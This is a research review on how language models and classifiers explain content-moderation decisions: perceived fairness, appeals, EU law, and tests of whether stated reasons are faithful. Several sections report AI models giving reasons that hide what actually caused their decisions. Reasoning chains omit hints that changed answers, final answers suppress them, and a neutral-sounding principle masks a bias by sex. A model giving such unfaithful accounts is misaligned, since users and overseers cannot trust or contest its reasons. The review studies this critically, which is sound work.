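Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether people accept a reason merely because it has the form of one. Their 4,250 participants in Germany matched the adult population up to 69 in age, gender and education. They read letters in which a public authority decided on an asylum seeker's transfer, a child's place in daycare and a student's admission to a master's programme. Each letter either had an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

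In the daycare case, the authority wrote to a mother that it could not offer her child a place. Some participants read only this decision. Others also read an empty reason, that the allocation was "based on the applicable regulations", or a general rule about capacity and distance from home. The two tailored versions included this rule and added either that her chosen centres were full or that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

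The table shows how much each kind of reason raised perceived fairness on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason. The fairness score averages the perceived fairness of the outcome and of the person's treatment.

| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Tailored: what caused the outcome | 0.82 | 1.22 |
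| Tailored: what would have changed it | 0.74 | 1.10 |

An empty reason, which said only that the decision followed the regulations, raised perceived fairness, even though a public authority is supposed to follow them anyway. Tailored reasons raised it two to four times as much, with the largest effect when the decision was automated. People rated human decisions about half a point fairer than automated ones when no reason was given, but only about 0.2 points fairer when the reason was tailored.

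This is the strongest evidence here that tailoring raises perceived fairness, but the results vary by case. For the university place, when a human had decided, the tailored reasons did no better than the empty one, and the general rule did significantly worse. That rule was much longer than those in the other two cases, and Henning and Langenbach suggest it may have overloaded readers, though the cases also differ in other ways.

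Gonçalves and colleagues found that adding a link to the guidelines made an algorithm's removal seem slightly less fair. Every notice in their experiment, including those with no further explanation, already stated that the post had broken the rules, so their baseline contained about as much information as the German empty reason. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with the German finding on the empty reason.

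A moderation notice that cites only "our community guidelines" is also close to an empty reason.

Henning and Langenbach did not vary whether the decisions were correct, and participants had no way of checking. A full daycare centre is a good reason for turning a child away, and they had no grounds for doubting it. The same letter would therefore have received the same ratings if the centres had had free places and the reason had been false.

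The researchers wrote the letters, and participants judged a stranger's application. Whether a daycare centre is full is also a simple question, and the paper doesn't show how people would respond to tailored reasons when a decision requires discretion, as many moderation decisions do.

### Being informed and being treated fairly

The German participants hardly distinguished between fair outcomes and fair treatment, and their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.88. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) used the example of a bank loan to show that more detailed questions can separate different kinds of fairness.

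Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan request an algorithm had rejected. The researchers varied three things. Some participants saw how much each factor had counted and what would have led to approval, while the rest saw only what information the bank had asked for. In some versions, a bank employee checked cases where the algorithm was unsure. In some versions, Kim could contest the decision, either by adding information or by asking a person to make a new decision.

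Explanations made people feel that Kim had been properly informed, and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors did not explain. The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and accounted for about 14% of the variation in fairness ratings on the same measure. The study found no evidence that human oversight made the procedure seem fairer, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect.

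Procedural fairness also mattered more to people's overall judgement than being well informed. Each extra point for procedural fairness went with 0.87 points more overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for each point of being well informed. These are associations between answers that the same people gave in one sitting, so they may exaggerate how much one judgement affects the other. Still, a single question about fairness could mix up two different reactions to a removal, "now I know why" and "I had a fair hearing", so the crossed experiment should measure both.

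Everyone in the study saw a rejection, and the applicant was fictional so that people's feelings about their own results wouldn't distort their answers. That control is sensible, but it leaves out how users feel when they are moderated themselves. The study also didn't vary whether the bank was right to reject Kim, and it didn't involve a language model. Loan decisions rest on numbers the bank can list, such as income and credit score, but no equally neat list would explain why Dana's quotation is acceptable.

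### When a language model writes the reasons

Film recommendations provide some evidence on tailored reasons written by a language model. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, compared generic and tailored explanations in an online experiment with 759 people and interviewed 30. Tailored explanations made people more eager to watch the films. References to earlier films could help, but too much detail could seem redundant, and the benefit was greater among people who already trusted the system. In an earlier study of 97 people by Lubos and colleagues, summarised in *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), participants preferred model-written explanations to the older kind and liked their detail and creativity.

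Recommendation is very different from moderation because a recommendation takes nothing away from the user and nobody has to prove that it was correct. People may enjoy a creative reason for watching a film, but a creative reason for removing a post is probably false. The finding about trust is more relevant. If it carries over to moderation, tailored removal messages would have the least effect on users who already distrust the platform, and these may include many of the people whose posts it removes.

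The closest match in technology is *Examining the Effect of Explanations of AI Privacy Redaction in AI-mediated Interactions* (Kaushik, Sap and Onoue, 2026), a study in which a language model removed content and explained why. In the study, 180 people asked a simulated researcher questions, and GPT-4.1 removed details that could identify individuals, such as names and ages, from the answers. Participants saw the redacted answers with no explanation, a general explanation of one or two sentences, or a thorough one of three to five sentences.

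People who received either kind of explanation were more confident that the system protected privacy, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their other ratings of the system as a whole, such as its reliability and predictability, did not improve significantly. The privacy result barely passed the usual threshold for significance, and it was one of seven questions. If explanations had no effect and the questions were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one significant positive result. Answers to similar questions tend to be correlated, so the true chance is probably lower, but the finding needs to be replicated.

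Participants who received explanations found them more useful for judging the system when it had removed more content. For example, they found thorough explanations more useful with heavy redactions than with light ones. A platform might therefore save its longer messages for when it removes a whole post, although longer messages on Reddit were associated with more trouble afterwards.

The participants were recipients of redacted messages, so they were more like forum members who find a gap in a thread than like Dana. They couldn't see what the model had removed, so they had to judge its decision from the remaining text and the explanation. Their confidence was justified, because the researchers found that at least 98% of the redacted answers contained no private information. But Kaushik and colleagues did not include a group in which the model removed harmless details or left private ones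 in. Adding that group and letting participants see the original text would make the study very close to the crossed experiment.

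## How can a model's stated reason differ from the cause of its decision?

A reader who can see the post and the rule can check whether a removal message describes them correctly, but not whether the stated reason is what caused the decision. The decision is calculated from everything in the model's input, and the explanation is separate text that may not reflect that calculation. How the stated reason can differ from the actual cause depends on which system made the decision and when the language model wrote the reason.

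### A classifier decides and a language model explains

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social network Bluesky labels images automatically. Software from the company Hive scores each image on 128 classes, and Bluesky's own rules turn the scores into labels. For example, an image with a self-harm score of 0.96 or more is labeled "self-harm".

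Suppose a platform that labels images with a classifier added a language model to explain the labels. The model would receive the image, the label and the policy, and might write that the picture shows a razor blade held against an arm. The blade may have triggered the label, but red paint on the sleeve may have triggered it instead. The language model's inputs don't show which one did, so its explanation is a guess, even if it describes the picture well.

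The platform could instead send a faithful message, such as "Our software scored your image above the limit for self-harm," but the author would learn almost nothing from it.

### A model decides and then justifies itself

Majumdar and colleagues tested models that can read both text and images on 4,000 Bluesky posts. Each model received the platform's policy and a post, and returned a label with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. In a follow-up message, the researchers asked the model for two or three sentences of explanation and exact quotations from the policy. They added, "Do not describe your reasoning process or alternatives you considered."

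The request made sense because the researchers wanted to compare the rules that different models used to support their decisions. But if a platform sent this text to users, they would be reading an argument for a verdict the model had already given. The model can see its verdict when it writes the explanation, so it can pick a rule that fits, whether or not that rule influenced the decision.

It is hard to tell from the results whether the rules a model quotes caused its decision. When two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, gave a post the same label, they tended to quote the same rules from the 177-rule policy (a rank correlation of 0.82). When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. This could be because the models read the rules differently and so reached different verdicts, or because each model reached its verdict in some other way and then found rules to match.

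The detailed rules may also have mattered less than the quotations suggest. Between 95% and 96% of a model's predictions stayed the same when the researchers changed how much of the policy they supplied. Many of the unchanged predictions may have been for easy posts, since a quarter of the collection is harmless posts from organisations such as news outlets and universities. Even so, a model can quote a detailed rule to support a label it would have chosen without seeing the rule.

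A reason can be defensible, and quote the policy word for word, without being the cause of the decision, because sometimes several reasons fit equally well. One post made a crude sexual remark about Christ and extended it to the reader. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerant because it targeted Christians, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it rude because of the language. When the models disagreed like this, two of the researchers judged which had the better decision and which had the better policy support. The researchers often disagreed too, with agreement scores of 0.27 and 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

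### A model reasons first but leaves something out

Having the model reason before it decides may be only a partial remedy. Reasoning models generate a long passage of working, known as a chain of thought, before their final answer. This working becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the verdict, but so can other factors that the working may not include.

Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues planted biases in test questions in 2023, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert or giving examples in which the correct answer always appeared in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards those the biases favoured, but their written reasoning never mentioned the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time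 and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered first without a hint, then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on it. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of the 10,276 cases, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

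The model acknowledged the hint least often when told that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (36%) or that a Stanford professor favoured that answer (54%). Similarly, a moderation prompt might mention that a classifier has already flagged the post, or that several members have reported it. If this changes the decision, the model's explanation may still mention only the post's wording.

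These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 83%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in Chen's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, looser criteria and updates to the model may explain the gap, so the higher figures are not good evidence that reasoning models have become more faithful since 2025.

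Users would usually see only a model's final answer, which mentioned the hint much less often than its reasoning did. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised, but the prompt could also explain it. Models were told to "select exactly one answer", and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not that reasoning mentions a hint. A moderated user would be uninformed either way.

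A model may have made its decision before writing its reasoning, even when the reasoning appears before the verdict. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion to Young's study, cites research that probed models' internal activity and found that some settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning.

### Accurate, faithful, both or neither

None of this means that the decisions themselves are wrong. Accuracy and faithfulness are separate, so all four combinations are possible.

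Suppose a model correctly removes Dana's full post but also wrongly removes a shorter version that doesn't mention the timber yard.

| | The stated reason caused the decision | Something else caused the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full post (removal is correct) | The model reacts to the workplace details and cites them | The model reacts to "vermin" but cites the workplace details |
| Shorter post (removal is wrong) | The model reacts to "vermin" and cites it | The model reacts to "vermin" but writes that the post harasses the man |

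The top-right combination is the hardest to notice because both the removal and the rule in the message are correct. But the model still treats quoted insults as insults, so it will wrongly remove the next post that quotes one to condemn it. In the bottom-left combination, Dana loses a harmless post, but the message at least reveals the error.

### Testing a reason by editing the post

To find out what caused a decision, a researcher can change one part of the post and see whether the decision changes too. Suppose that another member of the forum, Yusuf, writes:

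> As a Muslim dad on Mill Road, I'm telling the council: fix this crossing by Friday, or you'll hear from me every single day.

The forum removes Yusuf's post, and the message to him cites a "threatening tone towards council staff". He reasonably suspects that the word "Muslim" had something to do with the removal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) cites audits in which automated moderation was more likely to wrongly flag speech by or about marginalised groups.

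A researcher therefore prepares a polite version of the post, a version without the word "Muslim", and a version with both changes. Models can give different answers to the same input, so she submits each version 20 times. These invented results show how often the model removes each one:

| | Demanding tone | Polite tone |
|---|---|---|
| "Muslim dad" | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| "Dad" | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

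The tone made almost no difference. The model removed even the polite version when it contained "Muslim", and usually left the demanding version up when it didn't. Tone was neither necessary nor sufficient for the removal, so the message to Yusuf was unfaithful.

The test doesn't show why the word matters. The model might have learned to associate it with hostile posts, or the platform's hidden instructions might mention religion. The model might also react to any description of the author, which the researcher could check by trying "Christian dad" and "retired dad". She would need to test many more posts before concluding that the system is biased against Muslims in general.

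An edit can also change what a post means. Removing the word "Muslims" from an insult may turn hate speech into ordinary rudeness, in which case the decision should change. Testing with Yusuf's post avoids this problem because no rule makes his religion relevant to a complaint about a crossing.

Conclusions are harder to draw when the decision doesn't change. Suppose the model would remove Dana's post for either "vermin" or the timber yard. If the researcher cuts only one, the model still removes the post because of the other. Testing one edit at a time would suggest that neither matters. She has to cut both to find out that either one is enough.

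Asking the model which edit would have changed its decision would be easier, but the answer needs checking. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts such an answer as faithful only if the suggested edit flips the model's own prediction. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that models asked for the smallest such edit typically suggested changes too small to alter the prediction. When the edit didn't have to be the smallest, the suggestions usually worked but changed far more than necessary, which reveals little about what the decision depended on.

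### Testing explanations of hate speech

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, automate a version of the editing test. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average of four parts:

- whether the explanation states a conclusion (hateful or not hateful)
- quotation faithfulness, or how much the words it quotes affect the verdict
- whether it names a protected group, such as a religion or ethnicity
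- whether the verdict, the quotation and the group fit together.

Quotation faithfulness is the part that tests whether the quoted words caused the decision. The software replaces those words with a placeholder and measures how much the model's probability of "hateful" changes. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the explanation scores 0.7. An explanation that quotes nothing, or quotes the whole post, scores 0. If the message to Yusuf quoted his demand about Friday, it would score close to 0, because the model would still remove the post with those words hidden.

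Hu and Lee tested GPT-4o and six smaller open models on about 16,000 posts from six collections in English, Chinese and Korean. GPT-4o had the highest overall score on every collection, from 0.83 to 0.94. The results for HateCheck, one of the English collections, show how little accuracy reveals about faithfulness:

| Model | Accuracy | Quotation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 0.927 | 0.751 |
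| GPT-4o | 0.922 | 0.813 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.853 | 0.156 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.851 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.838 | 0.554 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.832 | 0.632 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.704 | 0.096 |

The four models in the middle are about equally accurate, but their quotation scores range from 0.16 to 0.63. Mistral-7B judged about 85% of the posts correctly, yet the words it quoted apparently had little to do with its verdicts, unless it often quoted nothing or everything.

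An explanation can also score as faithful when the verdict disagrees with the official label. One post attacks the Ku Klux Klan but uses the phrase "white trash", and its official label is non-hateful. An explanation that called the post hateful because of that phrase received a perfect faithfulness score.

The averages need careful interpretation because they combine scores with two different meanings. When the verdict is "not hateful", Hu and Lee reverse the calculation and use 1 minus the change in probability, so an explanation scores well if its quotation makes no difference.

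Some of the published figures also conflict with the published formulas. A "not hateful" verdict passes the consistency check only if the explanation names no protected group and its quotation score is below 0.3. On a collection called HASOC, 94.9% of GPT-4o's explanations passed the check, but only 52.7% named a group. At least 42.2% must therefore have passed without naming one, with quotation scores below 0.3. Even if all the others scored a perfect 1, the average could not exceed

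0.422 × 0.3 + 0.578 × 1 ≈ 0.70.

The paper reports 0.85. Either the software used a different formula or the table contains an error, so small differences between models shouldn't count for much.

Hu and Lee also compared their scores with the judgements of three people experienced in hate speech moderation, who rated 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. The scores matched the raters' judgements about as closely as the raters matched each other. But the raters saw only the post, the verdict and the explanation, so they had to guess whether the quoted words had influenced the model. The agreement suggests that high-scoring quotations look relevant, but it can't confirm that the quoted words caused the verdict.

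### Do the reasons hold together?

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, test a model's reasons as an argument, without changing the post. The model first labels a text as toxic or not toxic and lists its reasons. The researchers then ask whether it needs any more reasons. If the verdict was "toxic", they show the model each reason by itself and ask whether that reason is enough. If the verdict was "not toxic", they leave out one reason at a time and ask whether something is missing.

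They ran this on three Llama models and Ministral-8B, using five collections of toxic and harmless text. The table gives the lowest and highest averages for any model on any collection.

| Measure | What it captures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | How confident and relevant the reasons are | 0.54–0.72 |
| Diversity in support | How much the reasons differ from one another | 0.26–0.40 |
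| Unused internal information | New reasons drawn from the text when asked again (lower is better) | 0.49–0.66 |
| Unused external information | New reasons drawn from outside knowledge (lower is better) | 0.50–0.66 |
| Reason sufficiency | Whether each reason for "toxic" is enough by itself | 0.04–0.38 |
| Reason necessity | Whether each reason for "not toxic" is needed | 0.03–0.34 |

"Confidence" here comes from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, with more weight on the words that carry the meaning.

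The models could produce relevant reasons but were much worse at staying consistent with them. Llama-8B rated its reasons as sufficient for roughly 40–60% of texts, yet went on to add more reasons at least 80% of the time. Llama-70B, the largest model, upheld its full list for more than 90% of texts but did poorly when judging the reasons one by one.

Llama-8B had the best sufficiency scores, and they show how the measure works. Its average confidence that a single reason was enough was 0.606. The new reasons it then added scored 0.425 for informativeness, which counts against it:

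0.606 × (1 − 0.425) ≈ 0.35.

This is close to its reported average of 0.36.

Low scores here don't always mean bad reasoning. Mothilal and colleagues hold that any one reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient, because one violation is enough to cause harm. But the reasons for removing Dana's post under the privacy rule work only in combination. A stranger might not be able to find the man from his workplace, and certainly couldn't from his finishing time, but could from both together. A model that correctly called each reason insufficient on its own would lose points.

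These measures can expose a weak justification but can't identify what caused a decision, so even a high score wouldn't show that the model's reasons were faithful. For example, a model could say that Yusuf's tone was threatening, insist that this was enough to remove his post, and repeat the same reason when asked again. Its argument would be consistent even if it had removed the post because of his religion.

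### How much can a reader learn from the reasons?

Stated reasons can be informative even when they are incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it.

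The researchers divided the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible. If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain would be

(80 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70) ≈ 33%.

The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The similar cases differed in one or two features and came from real records, because artificial edits can produce inputs that don't look natural. Replacing words in a post with a placeholder, as Hu and Lee do, has the same drawback.

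Mayne and colleagues then swapped in explanations by other models that had given the same answer, and these were almost as helpful. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. The small difference suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack. But a well-informed guess could apparently have given readers most of the benefit. This is mildly encouraging for platforms that have a language model explain a classifier's decisions, though a language model may have less in common with a classifier than with another language model.

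Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that after reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong about what the model would do in a similar case. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so its decision depended on the pedestrians' sex even though the principle it cited sounded neutral.

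But this wasn't the usual pattern. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes to education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes to race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the failures happened because complicated judgements are hard to put into words, not because the models were hiding social bias. The moral dilemmas had the smallest average gain of any task, at 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. None of the tasks was moderation, but moderation also involves disputed moral judgements, so explanations of moderation decisions may be among the less informative ones.

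### Does the cause matter if the reason is good?

There is a serious argument that the cause of a decision doesn't matter if the stated reason is sound. A judge's written opinion sets out the law and the facts that support her ruling. She may have reached her conclusion on a hunch and found the arguments later, and nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain. The parties can check whether the law says what she claims and the facts support her, and a higher court can overturn her if they don't. On this view, a platform must give Dana a rule that her post really breaks, but it needn't explain the model's calculations, which she couldn't use anyway.

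For many removals, an explanation only needs to identify the rule and the content that broke it. If someone posts a stranger's phone number and the rules forbid it, it makes little difference to the poster whether the model also reacted to their spelling, provided that the platform removes everyone else's posts of strangers' phone numbers too.

A good justification is less useful when the model doesn't follow it. If the word "vermin" caused the removal but the message correctly cited the timber yard, Dana could cut the last sentence and still have the new version removed. Judges are usually expected to follow their published reasons in later cases, but language models aren't.

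Vague rules can also hide discrimination because they fit so many posts. A forum might forbid an "aggressive tone", and a model might ignore most aggressive posts but remove those by users who mention being Muslim. Each explanation could correctly cite a rule that the post broke, and none of these users could discover the discrimination without seeing the equally aggressive posts that the model left up.

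## What lets a user check or contest a model's explanation?

A user whose post was removed can't rerun the model on edited versions of it or see which similar posts the model left up. She has only the message explaining the removal, the published rules and perhaps an appeal form. Whether she can use these to show that the stated reason is wrong depends on what the platform tells her and who reads her reply.

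### The case for models as explainers

In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Huang (2024) argues that researchers pay too much attention to how often language models decide correctly. In some cases people will never agree on what the correct decision is. Even the US Supreme Court had dissenting opinions in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases it decided over 20 years.

Huang separates easy cases, which have an obvious answer, from hard ones. A case can be hard for any of four reasons:

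- **The context is unclear.** "William is such a Cheesehead" may be a friendly remark about a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but a Dutch reader may recognise a slur from the Second World War.
- **The rule is vague.** Meta removed a post wrongly attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels under a rule against "support or praise" for dangerous people, which gave no examples of either.
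- **Two rules or values conflict.** Facebook removed the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War because it shows a naked child, then restored it because of its historical importance.
- **The rule's wording conflicts with its purpose or with a higher principle.** Facebook's standards did forbid calling another user a "cowardly bot", but the Oversight Board held that removing the comment violated the company's own values and human rights law.

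Huang wants decisions in easy cases to be accurate, fast and transparent, but he thinks legitimacy matters more than accuracy in hard cases. Legitimacy here means whether the platform can justify its power over what people say and whether they accept that power. Users who lose a hard case are more likely to accept the result if the platform gives good reasons and lets them take part.

He therefore wouldn't have language models decide either hard or easy cases. Trained experts are better at the hard ones, and classifiers are faster and cheaper at the easy ones. Models would instead pick out the hard cases, give human moderators background information, write up the reasons for the moderators' decisions, and talk with users who want to contest them.

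Huang is right that a correct verdict isn't enough, but a reason can be false even when no verdict is clearly correct. Reasonable people could disagree about whether "a word" in Dana's post is a threat, but the explanation that Rule 2 forbids quoting insults is wrong. Moderators should therefore give accurate reasons even in hard cases with no agreed answer.

As evidence that models explain well, he also cites the finding by Wang, Hee and colleagues that GPT-3's explanations were fluent and persuasive, but in that experiment false explanations also changed people's judgements. He finds it promising that models which misunderstand a post can still explain it well once a person has supplied the verdict, but the same ability would let a model justify a moderator's mistaken verdict.

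Huang accepts that a convincing but misleading explanation is not a valid justification. He suggests that regulators could give users a right to contest explanations, or require developers to be more open about how they build the models.

That right would matter a great deal under his own proposal, because he would identify hard cases partly by the model's confidence, and he notes that models tend to be overconfident. If the model had high confidence that "vermin" broke Rule 2, Dana's case would count as easy. A human moderator would then see it only if Dana appealed, and a convincing message might persuade her not to.

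### Explaining appeals without deciding them

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civic freedoms, also favours a limited role for language models. In its report, Wisniak suggests models could notify users of decisions and explain them, for instance by finding the moments in an hour-long video that may have broken a rule. The user could then cut those moments or write a better appeal. Models could also sort appeals, but they shouldn't make substantive decisions about them, because a user may never reach a person if one automated system reviews another's decisions.

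A model meant only to sort appeals can end up deciding them. Wisniak describes a system that assesses whether a complaint needs further action and either answers it automatically or passes it to a human. If the automatic answer closes the case, the model has in effect rejected the appeal. A platform could avoid this by letting the model reorder the queue but never close a case.

Wisniak also warns that a model's explanation may misrepresent the decision or the policy, which makes it harder for users to seek a remedy. Responsibility becomes less clear when a platform uses another company's model. A platform that built its own classifier could retrain it after a mistake, but a platform and an outside supplier can each blame the other.

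### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 17 (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires a hosting service to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes a post, restricts payments or suspends an account, however it reached the decision. The requirement doesn't cover deceptive bulk advertising or users whose contact details the service doesn't have.

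*Statement of reasons*, a guide by the software vendor Logora, lists what such a statement must contain: the decision, the law or specific clause of the platform's terms it rests on, the facts and circumstances relied on, and the user's options for redress. The statement must also disclose whether the platform used automated means to detect the content or make the decision.

Article 20 covers complaints to the platform itself. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't rely on automation alone. Article 12 has a similar rule for ordinary contact with users, so a chatbot can't be the only way to reach a company.

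The Act doesn't expressly require a reason to be faithful. The best argument for an indirect requirement is that the platform must state the facts it relied on. If a model removed Dana's post because of "vermin" and the message cites the timber yard, the platform has arguably named facts it did not rely on. The platform could reply that it stands behind the timber-yard reason, as a judge stands behind her written opinion, whatever happened inside the model. The text doesn't settle this and sets no test for finding out what caused a model's decision.

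Another gap is that the duty to disclose automation covers how the platform found the post and reached its decision, but doesn't clearly cover whether a person or a model wrote the explanation. Suppose a volunteer removes Dana's post without leaving a note, and a language model guesses why. The platform could truthfully tell Dana that a person made the decision, and she would naturally assume the reason came from that person too.

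Article 15 requires platforms to publish yearly reports, though most small companies are exempt. Each report must include indicators of how accurate the platform's automated tools are, the number of complaints it received and the number of decisions it reversed.

Reversals are a poor measure of mistakes if explanations affect who appeals. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts a year, and 300 of the affected users appeal and win. The platform then introduces more persuasive explanations, and the next year only 150 users appeal and win. Reversals have halved, although the platform still wrongly removes 1,000 posts. To detect this, it would need people to review a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed.

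### Appeals and perceived fairness

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared different forms of appeal with having no appeal, in a large online experiment on automated moderation. None of the appeal designs made people see the algorithm's decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control.

People who wrote appeals almost always wanted a human to review the decision. They also objected to larger problems that a better appeal form can't fix, such as inconsistent enforcement and any use of automation.

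In the loan study by Yurrita and colleagues, by contrast, a right to contest did make the procedure seem fairer. Those participants read about a fictional applicant, and people may value a right to appeal in principle more than the experience of using it. But the two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether that explains the different results. Neither involved a language model, so the effect of adding a model's explanation to an appeal is also unknown.

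Appeals are still worth keeping despite the disappointing result from Vaccaro and colleagues. Their study measured what people thought of the system, but the main purpose of an appeal is to correct mistakes. An appeal that restores a harmless post is useful even if the user still thinks the platform is unfair. An appeal form that raised fairness ratings without correcting mistakes would do more harm, because people would trust a process that didn't work.

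Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* examines how real appeals can go badly. It studied people who had used the two platforms' automated appeals to try to recover their posts or accounts, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. It found worrying loopholes in the process. The participants' firsthand experience of moderation makes their reports valuable, but the study focused on groups that face particular barriers and can't show how often appeals fail for everyone else.

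*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, 2021) reports on design workshops with people from communities that had had trouble with moderation. Participants asked for representation, better communication and more compassion. The workshops produced proposals but did not test them. A language model could help with communication and could certainly produce compassionate wording, but its messages could not provide representation, which would require the platform to share some of its power.

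### Catching wrong advice

The best evidence on how to protect people from a model's mistakes comes from a different part of moderation, the reporting of illegal posts. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied people making these reports, who must say why a post is illegal. The 450 participants lived in Germany and were recruited through the research platform Prolific. None of them had had a post removed, and the AI assistant only advised them.

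Each person reviewed a feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German law, and chose the legal provision that each illegal post violated. The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to each of three groups. The first had no assistant. The second had an assistant that highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. The third had an assistant that set out arguments for and against several provisions without choosing one.

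Everyone with an assistant got correct advice about one illegal post and wrong advice about the other. In the third group, the wrong advice contained stronger arguments for the incorrect provision than for the correct one. The table shows how often people chose the correct provision.

| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

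Wrong advice lowered people's performance by about 41 percentage points when they saw a single recommendation, but only 8 points when they saw competing arguments. The competing arguments took longer to read. When the advice was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with them and 204 seconds with a single recommendation.

Which design is better overall depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If it is wrong in a share *w* of cases, the two are equally accurate when

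86.7(1 − *w*) + 46.0*w* = 82.0(1 − *w*) + 74.0*w*,

which gives *w* = 4.7 ÷ 32.7 ≈ 0.14. Above about one error in seven, people would do better with the arguments. That is close to the error rate of at least 15–20% that Gligoric reported for models judging posts that quote hate speech in order to object to it. The break-even point is only approximate, since the 4.7-point advantage of a single recommendation when the advice was right was not statistically significant.

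The wrong provision misled people most often when it was legally close to the right one. Accusing Dana of breaking Rule 2 is a mistake of this kind, because the rule does deal with words like "vermin". An accusation of selling drugs would be much easier to dismiss.

It isn't clear which feature of the third group's assistant protected people. It offered more arguments but also didn't highlight an answer, and removing the highlight alone might have been enough. In the experiment by Wang, Hee and colleagues, showing both sides cancelled the benefit of a good argument as well as the harm of a bad one. The accuracy tests in Sekwenz and colleagues' paper compare the two assistants only with each other, so they can't show that either is better than having no assistant.

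Choosing the right provision didn't help people explain their choice. Two trained coders rated the reasons participants wrote and found no reliable differences between the three groups. According to the paper's abstract, people given a single recommendation can write worse reasons than people given no help, but the results don't support this.

The closest parallel in moderation is a reviewer who receives an appeal along with the model's opinion of which rule applies. A message to the post's author could also list the rules the platform considered, which might help them notice that it had chosen the wrong one. However, the study did not test such messages on people whose posts had been removed.

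### When a community's rules become a prompt

To contest a reason, a user also needs someone who knows what the rule is supposed to mean. Neumann and colleagues argue that volunteer moderators learn this by applying their community's rules and debating difficult cases. If a model does that work from a written prompt, the volunteers lose expertise, the community loses some of the discussion through which its rules change, and members have less influence over decisions.

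On platforms with paid staff, policy specialists normally test and adjust their guidelines with help from moderators. Neumann and colleagues say that under policy-as-prompt, the resulting guidelines have to fit into an instruction written for a machine. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe their moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making, in plain language, but it doesn't expressly require them to publish the prompt.

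A community might also rewrite its rules to suit the model. Suppose the model on Dana's forum keeps removing posts that quote insults, despite the exception in Rule 2. The moderators could stop the errors by deleting the exception. The model's decisions would then match the rule, and its explanations would be correct. But members could no longer quote insults they had received, and Dana would have no grounds for an appeal, even though nobody had argued that such posts were harmful.

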